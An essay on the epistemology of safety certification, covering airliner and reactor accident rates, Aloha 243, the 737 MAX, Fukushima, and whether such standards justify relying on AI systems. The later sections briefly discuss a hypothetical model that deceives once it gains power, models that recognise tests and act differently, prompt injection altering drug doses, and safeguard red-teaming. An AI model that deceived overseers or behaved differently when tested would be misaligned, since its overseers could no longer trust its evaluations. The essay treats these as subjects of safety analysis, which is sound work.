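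Comparing the service record with the certification limit requires flight hours and the causes of accidents. Jets had flown 1.26 billion hours by the end of 2014, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and 1.97 billion by the end of 2025, according to Boeing. Subtracting roughly 60 million hours for 2015 leaves about 650 million hours from 2016 to 2025.

Boeing lists 31 fatal accidents in those ten years and attributes five mainly to failures of systems, components or engines. One of the two 737 MAX crashes is among the five. The other, in Indonesia, must be in a different category, since Boeing lists no such failures for airlines in Asia and the Pacific. Adding it makes six:

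6 ÷ (6.5 × 10⁸) ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

This is less than a tenth of the British budget of one severe accident in ten million hours for all of an aircraft's systems combined. The comparison is rough, because separate rules cover some engine failures, and a faulty system may have contributed to accidents in other categories. But even if systems had caused all 31 accidents, the rate would be about one in 21 million hours, still within the budget.

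The worldwide rate is much weaker evidence about any single failure condition, because one type of aircraft could have a condition far above the limit without changing that rate much, as the 737 MAX did.

### Why this record is surprising

Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can measure such low failure rates before an aircraft enters service. John Downer, the sociologist who studied the FAA's use of manufacturers' engineers, argues in *Rational Accidents* that the limits of tests and models should also make near-perfect reliability impossible to achieve, yet jetliners appear to achieve it.

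Downer's argument begins with the difference between a test and real use. Suppose engineers test a hinge in dry air because they think humidity doesn't matter. If they are wrong, they have probably made the same mistake in designing the hinge, so it will pass the test and fail in the tropics. They could test it in humid air too, but they would still be assuming that salt, vibration and many other factors don't matter. Downer (2019) argues in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* that the factors that might matter are potentially infinite, while testers can control only a finite number.

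The problem gets worse as the required reliability rises. An engineer who promises one failure in 10,000 hours can ignore a condition that arises once in a million hours, but if she promises one in a billion, she has to know about that condition and many rarer ones. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer calls this a "march of nines" because each nine added to a reliability such as 99.99 percent requires knowledge of events ten times rarer.

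This proves that engineers cannot be certain of such a figure, but "impossible" is too strong. Many of the things they overlook will be harmless, and backups or safety margins will contain the effects of others. The danger is greatest when the same mistaken belief undermines both a part and the backup or margin meant to protect against its failure.

### Aloha Airlines flight 243

On April 28, 1988, a Boeing 737 on a short flight between Hawaiian islands lost an 18-foot section of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, was swept out and died. The pilots landed with everyone else alive.

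Boeing had designed the fuselage to survive a tear. Straps divided the metal skin into panels about ten inches square, so that a crack would turn when it reached a strap and the skin would flap open, releasing the air pressure safely. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. Engineers expected tiny fatigue cracks around the rivets to grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them long before they reached that length.

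*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) explains why the tests supported these beliefs. Boeing thought a broken engine blade would cause the worst tear, so it drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised fuselage, and the skin flapped open as planned. It also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the number of flights in the aircraft's intended life, without producing major cracks.

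But the test fuselage was new, dry and properly glued. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, and the glue between its metal sheets had failed in places. Salt water got in and corroded the metal, which put extra stress on the rivets. Small cracks formed along a whole row of them and then joined almost at once into a crack too long for the straps to stop.

Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a false technical belief that people had good reasons to hold. He distinguishes it from the sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accident", in which several small faults combine in a way nobody foresaw. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, stuck valves and misleading indicator lights together caused a partial meltdown. That combination may never recur, and engineers already knew that valves stick. Engineers learn something new from an epistemic accident, which will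 probably recur until someone corrects the false belief.

Aloha 243 is a less pure example than Downer suggests, because the aviation industry already knew that some early 737s had poorly bonded joints that could crack. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, blamed Aloha's maintenance programme for missing the damage. It also criticised the FAA for requiring inspections of only some of the joints Boeing had wanted airlines to check. The airline replied that it had complied with the FAA's requirements. Better inspections might well have saved the aircraft, but engineers were still wrong to believe that the straps would contain a tear, even though Boeing's tests had given them good reason to believe it.

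### Learning from crashes

If tests cannot find all of engineers' false beliefs, they cannot fully explain why jetliners are safe. Downer argues that jetliners became safe because the industry learned from failures in service. Investigators examined each accident closely to find out what engineers had misunderstood, and manufacturers changed their designs slowly enough that the lessons still applied to the next model. The fleet was also large enough for rare problems to appear. An FAA administrator told Congress in 1980 that understanding aircraft was "a fifty-, sixty- or seventy-year process".

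If investigators cannot find the cause of a crash, the same fault can cause another, as happened with the de Havilland Comet, an early jetliner. One Comet broke up over the Mediterranean in January 1954, and another did about three months later. Investigators recovered enough wreckage to establish that metal fatigue was responsible only after the second crash. Many people have died while the industry learned from accidents, and Boeing counts 645 fatal jet accidents since 1959.

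The Boeing 787 is a partial test of Downer's claim that stable designs matter, because its fuselage is mostly carbon-fibre composite instead of aluminium. Its new lithium-ion batteries fit the claim well. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours, but two batteries failed in January 2013, before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours. Regulators grounded the aircraft, and Boeing put the batteries in steel enclosures. The composite fuselage fits the claim less well, because by the end of 2025 Boeing listed no 787 as destroyed or damaged beyond repair in an accident, apart from the excluded Air India aircraft. Engineers can apparently make some large changes safely, perhaps because they know which properties of the old material they must replace.

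### How often reactor cores melt

Reactors have had far less time to teach engineers anything. They have accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years, meaning years of operation by one reactor. That is about 175 million hours, which the world's jets now fly in a little over two years. The accident rate depends heavily on what we count:

| Accidents counted | Number | Approximate reactor-years | Frequency per reactor-year |
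|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island and Fukushima, in ordinary water-cooled reactors only | 2 | 16,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| The same, counting each of the three reactors that melted at Fukushima | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same, plus four accidents in early or unusual reactors | 9 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,200 |

One of the four extra accidents involved the breeder reactor near Detroit that the unions had tried to stop. Some of its fuel melted in 1966, five years after the Supreme Court allowed its construction, but no one was hurt. The others were at Lucens in Switzerland in 1969 and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Including them makes sense for estimating how often reactor designers have been wrong, but less sense for estimating how dangerous a modern plant is.

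The predictions vary even more than the counts. The French manufacturer Areva told British regulators that its new EPR design would suffer core damage once in 1.6 million reactor-years, according to Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*. At that rate, the expected number of accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be

20,000 ÷ 1,600,000 = 0.0125

Downer and Ramana conclude that catastrophic reactor accidents have been orders of magnitude more frequent than official assessments predicted. The world has had three, even counting Fukushima as a single accident, which is 240 times the predicted number.

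But none of the reactors that melted was an EPR. In 1975 a study led by Norman Rasmussen for the American regulator estimated that a reactor of that period would melt about once in 20,000 years. If that rate had applied to every reactor, the expected number of accidents would be one, and the chance of at least three would be about 8 percent. The record therefore suggests that the estimated rate was too low, but doesn't quite rule it out. Counting the three Fukushima meltdowns separately gives five accidents and cuts the chance to about 0.4 percent, but this calculation treats accidents as independent, and one tsunami caused all three of those meltdowns.

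Operating experience can neither confirm nor refute the EPR's predicted core damage rate of once in 1.6 million reactor-years. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that core damage is rarer than that would take 4.8 million reactor-years without an accident, or 12,000 years for a fleet of 400 identical reactors. Downer and Ramana point out that people trust engineers largely because they can see that bridges stand and phones connect. Claims about reactor meltdowns benefit from that trust, although nobody can check them in the same way.

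Downer therefore thinks aviation's success does not carry over to reactors. Reactors are too few, their designs vary too much, and an accident can cost more than a trillion dollars, so nobody could accept hundreds of accidents in order to learn from them. The difference is partly one of degree, because nuclear engineers also learn from failures, such as pumps that stick and generators that fail to start, and the industry changed its operators' training after Three Mile Island. But a long record of individual generator failures would not show that a flood could disable all the generators together.

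### What people believed about the sea at Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant's outside power. The reactors shut down and the emergency generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the plant, which stood on ground about ten metres above sea level. It disabled most of the generators and electrical equipment, and three reactor cores melted.

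The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi plant planned in the 1960s for a tsunami of about three metres, and its operator, TEPCO, later raised the figure to nearly six. Downer calls the 2011 disaster at least partly an epistemic accident. He argues that the original figure rested on the best seismology of its time, and that regulators could not have caught the error because their models assumed the same maximum earthquake. In a footnote, he concedes that the plant may not have reflected the best seismology available by 2011, which would weaken his case.

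In 2008, TEPCO engineers calculated from a government earthquake forecast that a tsunami could reach almost 16 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Managers asked for further study instead of building defences. The calculation gave the company a strong reason to doubt that the plant was safe, and asking for further study did not resolve that doubt.

Even the claim about the 1960s is doubtful. At Onagawa, a plant closer to the epicentre, planners had considered the great tsunami of 869 and chosen ground nearly 15 metres above the sea. The 2011 tsunami was about 13 metres high there, and the reactors shut down safely. The planners had left a margin for error in their estimates, although they had not predicted the 2011 earthquake.

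### What Boeing believed about pilots

The 737 MAX updated an aircraft that airlines had flown for half a century, so its design had much of the stability that Downer recommends. Its larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the tail to push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle.

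On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a sensor gave a false high reading, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people. The software did what Boeing had specified, so the mistake was in the requirements, as it had been with the Airbus in Warsaw.

Boeing's main false assumption was that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail by the software as a familiar fault and react within about four seconds. It therefore classed the failure as "major" in normal flight, so the rule against catastrophic single failures did not apply. This allowed a system capable of crashing the aircraft to depend on one sensor, although the 737 MAX carried two. Late in development, Boeing also roughly quadrupled how far the software could move the tail each time it activated.

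The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' reactions had not reproduced a failed sensor, which set off several other alarms in the real flights. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. One realistic simulator session might have exposed the mistake, without any new discovery about aerodynamics or human behaviour.

Rushby writes that MCAS appears to have "violated every principle and process of safety engineering and assurance". This is a little too sweeping, because FAA guidance did let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly to some failures. An inspector who accepted Boeing's classification could have found the single sensor permissible. But Boeing had poor evidence for its assumption about pilots. Downer largely agrees with Rushby, calling the crashes the result of "avoidable design shortcomings". He says the same of the panel that blew out of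 an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, apparently because someone had left out the bolts.

The 737 MAX also shows that the value of learning from an accident depends on how people respond to what they learn. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying, and the second crash came 19 weeks after the first. According to Boeing, the MAX had 0.27 fatal crashes per million departures by the end of 2025, compared with 0.08 for the previous generation of 737s. Both MAX crashes happened in the aircraft's first two years of service.

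### Bad standards or bad compliance

Rushby says that failures of the assurance process, such as Fukushima and MCAS, do not invalidate his account of why certification works. He wants assurance cases to be strict enough that reviewers can reliably detect and reject flawed ones. Downer argues that some false beliefs will survive any review, because the reviewers share them and the warning signs are indistinguishable from the ordinary small irregularities of a working system.

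Rushby's view better explains the 737 MAX crashes, and Fukushima from 2008 onwards. In both cases people could have found the error with methods they already had, and people at TEPCO, Fukushima's operator, did find it. Aloha 243 supports Downer more, because the best tests of the day had missed how the cracks would join. Better maintenance might still have prevented that accident, though. The two views are less opposed than they look, since a system that meets Rushby's standard can still fail.

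Either view is easy to defend in hindsight. After any accident, a critic can find a hazard that the engineers should have considered and say they did not follow the standard properly, while a defender can almost always find a reason the engineers' belief seemed sensible at the time.

A fairer test would hide the outcome from the reviewers. Researchers could give experienced reviewers the original safety documents for a mix of systems, some of which later failed because of a false assumption, and ask which assumptions they would reject. Obscure cases would work better than famous ones because the reviewers would be less likely to recognise the accidents. If the reviewers found most of the assumptions that led to failures and raised few false alarms about the other systems, Rushby's explanation would gain support. Downer's would gain support if they missed those assumptions, or could catch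 them only by objecting to nearly everything.

Accident reports could provide a second kind of evidence if researchers recorded whether investigators found a new engineering fact or only a failure to apply a known one. Downer predicts that epistemic accidents are more common in highly innovative systems, so investigators should find new facts more often after accidents involving novel designs. If most of those accidents also came from neglect of established practice, his theory would explain much less than he thinks.

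However, the reports available for such a study are incomplete. According to IATA, countries completed only 63 percent of the investigations from 2019 to 2023 in line with their treaty obligations. The share was 78 percent in North America and 19 percent in Africa, which also had the highest accident rate of any region in 2025.

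## Would a knowledge requirement rule out accepted engineering judgements?

Engineers have been wrong about metal fatigue, tsunamis and pilots' reactions, yet hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to board an airliner. The parity argument uses judgements like this one to test a proposed standard of evidence:

1. If the standard is correct, people may rely on a safety-critical system only when they meet it.
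2. Nobody meets the standard for the airliners, bridges and medicines in everyday use.
3. People may rely on those airliners, bridges and medicines.
4. So the standard is not correct.

Someone who wants to keep the standard must either show that people meet it or deny that they may rely on these systems. Which reply is more plausible depends on how one interprets the standard, since "you must know that it is safe" can mean several things.

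### Four standards and three systems

A person might be expected to have any of the following before relying on a system:

- certainty that it will not fail catastrophically
- knowledge that it will not, which may not require certainty
- knowledge that the chance of such a failure is below a limit
- a well-supported belief that the chance is below the limit

Suppose a regulator who has read all the evidence applies these standards to one flight of an airliner type certified last month, one flight of another that has flown for decades, and one year's operation of a reactor of a new design. Her limit for the aircraft is the old British one of one catastrophic accident caused by aircraft systems per ten million flight hours, and her limit for the reactor is one core-damage accident per 100,000 years.

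| Standard | Newly certified airliner | Long-serving airliner | New reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty that it will not fail | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Knowledge that it will not fail | Disputed | Disputed | Doubtful |
| Knowledge that the chance is below the limit | Doubtful | Met | Not met |
| Well-supported belief that the chance is below the limit | Met | Met | Depends on the analysis |

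No one can be certain of safety in any of the three cases, because birds could bring down either aircraft and an unforeseen flood could reach the reactor. The parity argument works well against a requirement of certainty, which would also rule out crossing bridges.

Whether anyone can know that a particular flight will not fail depends on whether a very high probability can ever be enough for knowledge, which philosophers dispute. The claim that a reactor's core will not melt this year is harder to defend. Reactor cores have melted about once in 4,000 to 8,000 reactor-years, while airlines have one fatal accident in 5.6 million flights. On that record, the claim about the reactor is roughly a thousand times more likely to be false than the claim about the flight.

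Of the three, only the long-serving airliner has a record of its own that can show its failure rate is below the limit. Suppose the type has flown 200 million hours and its systems have caused five catastrophic accidents. If its true rate were at the limit, we would expect 20 such accidents, and the chance of five or fewer would be about one in 14,000. The regulator therefore knows that the type's average rate has been low enough. She can extend this conclusion to next month's flights if no important change is under way, such as the corrosion in Aloha's 19-year-old 737.

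Suppose the new type has flown 5,000 test hours without an accident. Its accident rate could still be as high as one in 1,700 hours by the rule of three, so nearly all of the regulator's confidence must come from the certification process. Suppose also that 40 earlier types went through the same process and 38 stayed within the limit. The rule that Littlewood and Strigini used for fault-free programs then gives the next type a 39/42 chance, or about 93 percent, of staying within it. That is good support for a belief but seems too weak for knowledge, since the regulator had equally good evidence about the two types that exceeded the limit.

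The reactor's makers might calculate a rate of one core-damage accident in a million years, a tenth of the limit. But no reactor will run long enough to confirm this, and if they overlooked a kind of flood that would damage the core once in 10,000 years, the true rate would be ten times the limit. Whether the regulator's belief that the reactor meets the limit is even well supported depends on how hard independent reviewers have searched for such causes. She could probably know a weaker claim, such as that the core will melt less than once in 1,000 years, because the world's reactors have done better than that even on the least favourable count of past accidents.

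For a long-serving airliner, the regulator meets the requirement to know that the chance is below a limit, so the parity argument has to use a new type of airliner against that requirement. Most people think passengers may board a new type in its first year of service, and if nobody ever had, no type would have acquired the record that makes knowledge possible. A defender of the requirement could propose that new types carry only cargo at first, but the crew would still be relying on the aircraft.

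### Knowing a rate and knowing a probability

In the table, the chance of failure is a system's actual rate of failure in service, which nobody can observe directly. But "chance" can also mean epistemic probability, which depends on what the regulator knows. One can be above the limit while the other is below it.

Suppose good airliner types have a tenth of the permitted failure rate and bad ones have ten times the permitted rate. If there is a 93 percent chance that the new type is good, then its probability of failure per hour, as a multiple of the limit, is

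0.93 × 0.1 + 0.07 × 10 ≈ 0.8

The regulator may know that this probability is below the limit without knowing that the aircraft is one of the good ones. With the reactor it can be the other way round. Suppose she is 99 percent confident in the calculated rate of one in a million years, but thinks that if the analysts have missed something, the rate is one in 1,000:

0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

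Her belief that the reactor's core damage rate is below one in 100,000 is well supported, yet on her evidence the probability of core damage is slightly above one in 100,000. Nearly all of that probability comes from her 1 percent doubt about the analysis.

A new airliner can meet a knowledge requirement about epistemic probability, so the parity argument fails against that version of the requirement. But meeting it takes little more than a careful assessment of the evidence, which people who think justified belief is enough would also require. The requirement is a real alternative to their view only if it is about the actual rate, and then it seems to rule out the first year of flights.

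### Can a passenger know that her flight will land?

At a rate of one fatal accident in 5.6 million flights, a passenger's flight is about as likely to be safe as a ticket in a 5.6-million-ticket lottery is to lose. If nobody can know that a ticket will lose, it is hard to see how she can know that her flight will land safely.

The same problem arises for everyday knowledge. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel asked in 1990 whether a man who parked his car half an hour ago knows where it is. He seems to know, but thieves steal a few cars every day, and his evidence does not rule out that his was one of them. Someone who denies that the passenger knows her flight will land would probably have to deny that the man knows where his car is.

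One reply is that the passenger has better evidence than the odds. An airliner crash must have some explanation, such as a broken part or a pilot's mistake, whereas a lottery ticket can win without anything having gone wrong, since one of them had to win. Another philosopher, Martin Smith, has argued that evidence justifies a belief when we would need an explanation of this kind if the belief turned out to be false. By that test, the passenger is justified in believing that she will land, but the ticket holder is not justified in believing that he will lose.

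This reply works less well for failures that are a matter of chance. Suppose an engineer has calculated that two valves will both fail on one flight in ten billion. If both failed tonight, investigators could explain the crash by the failures, but there might be no further reason why they happened on this flight. The engineer's evidence that the valves won't both fail is much like the ticket holder's evidence that the ticket will lose. Oddly, a passenger who has never heard of the valves might then know that the flight will land, while the engineer who did the calculation does not.

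### Knowing it of each flight and of all flights

Airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025. Suppose that at the start of the year someone had given an analyst a list of every flight that would have no fatal accident, without telling her how he chose them. If a passenger can know that her own flight will land safely, the analyst could know the same about each flight on the list, given similar evidence. She could then apparently combine this knowledge to know that all of them would land safely.

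But the list contains almost every flight of the year. At one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, the expected number for the year was about 6.9, and the chance of none at all was

e^(−6.9) ≈ 0.001

The analyst would therefore know something that, on her own evidence, was 99.9 percent likely to be false, which is absurd. Either she does not know that each flight will land, or someone can know each of many things without knowing that all of them are true.

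The second option is more attractive, since small chances of error add up. If it is right, an engineer could know that each of the 100 premises in an assurance case is true and deduce from them that a lift is safe, yet still not know that it is safe. A regulator could not come to know that the lift is safe by checking the premises one at a time.

The requirement to know that no catastrophic failure will occur is too strict for regulators, whatever we say about lotteries. Unlike a passenger, who relies on one flight, a regulator relies on a whole fleet. If the fleet is large, she has excellent reason to think that it will have some catastrophic accidents, even if its systems fail at a tenth of the rate the British limit allows.

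### What engineers know without being certain

Fallibilists hold that people can know something without being certain of it. On this view, engineers know a great deal. They know that a particular bridge will carry a 40-tonne lorry because they know how strong the steel is, have inspected the welds and have left a wide safety margin. They cannot rule out a flaw that every inspection missed, but nobody can rule out every possible error about anything.

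A fallibilist can therefore accept a knowledge requirement and still cross bridges. She holds that some people meet the standard, so she need not argue about whether people may rely on what they merely accept.

David Lewis complained in 1996 that fallible knowledge "just sounds contradictory". It is strange to say, "I know that the bridge will hold, but it might collapse." A fallibilist can answer that the sentence is misleading but not false, because an engineer who mentions a possible collapse suggests that it is worth worrying about, which she would not do if she knew that the bridge was sound. This explanation seems fair, though it leaves open how much possibility of error is compatible with knowledge. Fallibilists who deny that we can know a lottery ticket will lose also have to explain why a belief with a higher chance of error can sometimes be knowledge when one with a lower chance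 is not.

### Confidence without proof

Two AI researchers, Rohin Shah and David Krueger, discussed a similar question in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), on a website for people who work on AI safety. Shah had often heard that nobody should build powerful AI without something close to a proof that it will be beneficial. He said this could mean that building it without such a proof would be irresponsible when so much is at stake, which is a moral claim, or that catastrophe would be nearly inevitable, which is a prediction. He was unsure about the moral claim and rejected the prediction.

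Shah argued that there are many ways to become confident without proof or trial and error. He does not use trial and error to catch a flight, for example, but he has no proof that his plan will work either. Krueger agreed that people underrate this point, but replied that "we have no idea what epistemological principles explain" such successes. He argued that we therefore do not know that our confidence is justified, even about boarding flights, since a person can feel very sure and still be very likely to be wrong.

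The knowledge requirement is too strong as a general rule. Travellers nearly always catch their flights, which is good evidence that their planning works, and patients had good evidence that aspirin relieved pain long before anyone could explain why. If we had to know a principle that justified our confidence before it could be justified, we would presumably need a further principle to justify our confidence in that one.

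Krueger's worry is more serious in unfamiliar cases, because someone who does not know why a way of reasoning works cannot tell where it will fail. He expected informal reasoning to work fairly well early in the development of advanced AI, but mistakes to become more likely as people dealt with systems much more intelligent than themselves.

Catching a flight is also an easy example, since a traveller who fails only misses a trip. Another participant thought the standard should depend on what an argument is for. A rough argument that a system is dangerous can be enough reason not to switch it on, but an argument for switching it on should rest on a few very probable assumptions that together rule out catastrophe.

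Requiring proof would not remove the need for judgement. Another participant in the discussion observed that turning "running this AI system will be beneficial" into a formula is an informal process in which people make mistakes. Researchers could become confident in the formula only by trying hard to find flaws in it and failing, which is how Rushby wants engineers to test an assurance case.

### Endless hypotheses about a language model

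Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that no amount of evidence would let researchers reliably establish that a large language model is "aligned", meaning that human values guide its behaviour.

Arvan (2025) begins by noting that these models have an enormous number of adjustable parameters and can face a practically unlimited number of situations. A model could therefore have learned any of endlessly many functions, or rules for responding. Researchers can test how it behaves or study its inner workings, but their evidence will always be finite.

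He then compares two functions a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell humans the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie for its own purposes. Everything researchers observe before that date fits both functions, so they cannot tell which one the model has learned until it is too late. The date has since passed, but that hardly affects the argument, because the evidence still fits the same function with a later date. Arvan thinks giving the model a better goal would not help either, because it might have learned a harmful interpretation of that goal.

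His remedy is to control AI the way societies control people, with police, armed forces and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But the evidence that deterrence works is also finite, and it is consistent with the hypothesis that deterrence will stop working next January. If a finite record can never support a prediction, nobody has reason to expect the remedy to work.

### Emeralds and bridges

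The philosopher Nelson Goodman used this kind of example in the 1940s and 1950s. Something is "grue" if it is observed and green, or unobserved and blue. Warren (2021) notes that every emerald we have observed is both green and grue, yet we take this as evidence that all emeralds are green, not that all are grue. Explaining why is known as the new riddle of induction.

The parity argument is strongest here, because the riddle applies equally to a bridge. Suppose lorries have crossed one safely for 50 years. This record fits both the hypothesis that the bridge will go on carrying lorries and the hypothesis that it will carry them until midnight tonight and then collapse. Another load test this afternoon could not settle which is true. The number of possible situations does not distinguish language models from bridges, because a bridge can also face endless combinations of traffic, wind and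 temperature. So if Arvan's two functions show that nobody can have good enough evidence to rely on a language model, the two hypotheses about the bridge show the same about bridges.

Philosophers disagree about how to solve the riddle. Goodman's answer was that "green" is entrenched, meaning roughly that people have often used it to make predictions, while "grue" is not. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, remarks that this answer has received surprisingly little attention. Warren describes a popular strategy, which is to point out that if nobody had observed a certain green emerald, it would still have been green but would not have been grue. Looking at emeralds does not affect their colour, so the ones we have seen are a fair guide to the rest.

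Similarly, a bridge that carried a test lorry would have carried it even if nobody had been measuring. We can be less sure that a language model would have given the same answer outside a test, because it may be able to recognise tests. This is a specific reason to doubt the test results, and a much better one than the mere existence of a hypothesis that the system's behaviour will change on a certain date.

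### From the number of hypotheses to their probability

In the academic paper behind his article, Arvan draws the stronger conclusion that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment. He bases this on the claim that the misaligned functions that fit any body of evidence infinitely outnumber the aligned ones.

The number of hypotheses does not determine how probable each one is. In an endless list of hypotheses, some must be more probable than others. If they all had the same probability, the total would exceed 100 percent, unless that probability was zero, in which case the total would be zero.

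Suppose an engineer is 90 percent confident that a model will always tell the truth. She gives a probability of 5 percent to its starting to lie in the first year, 2.5 percent to its starting in the second, and so on, halving the figure each year:

0.05 + 0.025 + 0.0125 + … = 0.1

The infinitely many hypotheses in which the model eventually lies then have a total probability of 10 percent. After three years of truthful answers, those not yet ruled out account for only 1.25 percentage points of that total, so her confidence that the model will always tell the truth rises to 0.9 ÷ 0.9125, or about 98.6 percent.

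This does not show that the model is safe, because the 90 percent was an assumption. If she had started at 1 percent, with the rest divided in the same way, three years of truthful behavior would have brought her to only about 7.5 percent. Rushby's argument about software also depends on how confident an engineer is beforehand that a program has no faults. To show that misalignment is probable, Arvan would need evidence about what training tends to produce.

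A natural reason to give the dated hypotheses a low probability is that they are more complicated. Goodman's riddle also challenges this reason, because a language with "grue" as a basic word would need a longer definition of "green". Scorzato, in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, proposes defining the complexity of a theory's assumptions together with what we can measure directly. A colour meter, for example, can detect green without any record of which emeralds people have already seen.

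Some worrying hypotheses are as simple as the reassuring ones. The *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* describes an AI whose goal is to produce whatever a program recognises as a smiling face. In a laboratory, the best it can do is make the scientists smile, so it seems to want people to be happy. With enough power, it might cover the universe with cameras pointed at pictures of smiling faces. "It wants smiles" fits the laboratory evidence as well as "it wants people to be happy", and involves no arbitrary date. The equivalent for a bridge is the hypothesis that salt is corroding its joints, a kind of possibility that engineers do investigate.

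### Extrapolating from tests

If a bridge carries a 60-tonne lorry, engineers can infer that it will carry a 40-tonne one in the same place. They can also calculate how it will respond to loads that nobody has tried, because they have a theory of how steel bends and breaks. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models, and a model that solves a hard problem may fail at an easier one. Arvan also points out that no safety test has shown how a model behaves when it actually has power over people, for example through control of critical infrastructure, so researchers have to extrapolate from simulations. This objection is far stronger than his argument about dates, and it applies less to bridges than to language models.

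John Wentworth, another participant in the 2019 discussion, objected to the parity argument on similar grounds. Shah had suggested that engineers get most of their confidence from testing, such as crashing cars or putting rockets in wind tunnels. Wentworth replied that every engineering discipline he had studied starts from an understanding of the system and uses tests to check for anything missed. He also argued that engineers make a beam twice as strong as it needs to be, whereas in AI nobody knows "what number we could double" to make a system safer. He valued proofs mainly as a sign that people understand what they have built.

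The contrast is less sharp than Wentworth suggests. Flight-control software has no safety factor either. Boeing understood its 737 fuselage well enough to design tests for it, but those tests supported a false belief about how it would tear. Doctors can prescribe drugs that nobody understands, because a good trial uses patients much like those who will later take the drug. People can manage with either a good theory or tests that closely resemble later use, but with neither they can infer very little from a clean test record.

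### Accepting a system and being justified in relying on it

The parity argument assumes that people may rely on the systems they commonly accept, but people have accepted dangerous things. In the late 1950s, doctors in many countries gave thalidomide to pregnant women, and thousands of babies were born with severe defects. A standard that ruled out prescribing it to them would not have been too strict.

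So the argument needs better support than public acceptance. Airliners have that support because their accident record is strong evidence that flying is safe. If a standard of evidence ruled out all flying, we would have more reason to doubt the standard than to stop flying.

A critic of new reactors can argue that people may rely on a reactor only if they know that its risk is below the limit, that nobody knows this about a new design, and that we should therefore not rely on it. The defender of reactors agrees that nobody meets this standard, but rejects the standard instead of the reactor. The safety record of airliners does not answer the critic, because it is no evidence about how often a new reactor will melt down.

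The defender could instead keep the knowledge requirement and loosen the limit on how often a reactor may melt down. If a regulator knows that a reactor will melt down less than once in 1,000 years, and that its containment would probably protect people nearby, she might reasonably prefer it to a coal plant that will certainly pollute the air. That could justify one reactor, but 400 reactors that each melted down once in 1,000 years would have a meltdown every two and a half years on average. To approve a large fleet, she would need a much tighter limit, and she could not know that the reactors met it, even if she believed they did.

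## Do the same standards justify relying on AI systems?

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to read patients' notes and set the doses on their drug pumps. A wrong dose could kill someone, and nobody can prove that the model will always choose a safe one. But nobody can prove that the pump's motor will never fail either, so the lack of proof does not settle whether the hospital may rely on the model. That depends on how far engineers' usual reasons for trusting a system also apply to the model.

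### What engineers have and AI developers often lack

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases depend on a precise specification, hazards that engineers can list, and a design that stays fixed after approval. Engineers can specify that a lift must never move with its doors open. But developers train a language model on a simple goal, such as predicting the next word, and discover afterwards what it can do. The hospital could still specify some requirements, such as a maximum dose for each drug, but not everything that makes a dose right for a particular patient.

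Engineers also know most of the ways a valve can fail, but language models have surprised their developers with failures such as prompt injection, in which a model treats text in a document as an instruction. A sentence pasted into a patient's notes might then change the dose. Minor changes in how people phrased harmful requests also made leading models switch between refusing and complying at rates of 5 to 20 percent, according to a finding cited in *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026).

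A stable design is the easiest of these supports to restore. The company that runs a language model may update it without telling the hospital, and a new prompt or database connection can also change the model's behavior. But the hospital could insist on a fixed version and repeat its tests before accepting any change.

The hospital could also gather experience by letting the model propose doses while nurses continue to set them. If the model proposed no dangerous dose in 30,000 cases, the hospital could use the rule of three to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the model would propose one in fewer than one in 10,000 cases, provided later patients were similar. Nobody can safely gather experience this way about a harm so large that it must not happen even once.

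Finally, a language model may recognise a test and behave differently, which a bridge cannot do.

An AI system can have some of these supports without the others. A small neural network that warns pilots of collisions has a narrow task and a fixed design, while an agent that can operate any program on a computer may have neither. A single verdict on whether relying on "AI" is justified would therefore make little sense.

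### Arguments that a frontier model is safe

Researchers have begun to adapt safety cases to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Steve Barrett and colleagues, distinguishes three main types of argument.

An inability argument is an argument that a model cannot do a certain kind of harm, even without safeguards. For example, to support the claim that a model cannot help criminals break into computers, skilled testers would try hard to get such help from it. The argument fails if they did not try hard enough, or if someone later finds a better way to use the model.

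A control argument is that safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or limits on what it can access, would prevent the harm even if the model could cause it. The evidence comes from having people try to defeat the safeguards.

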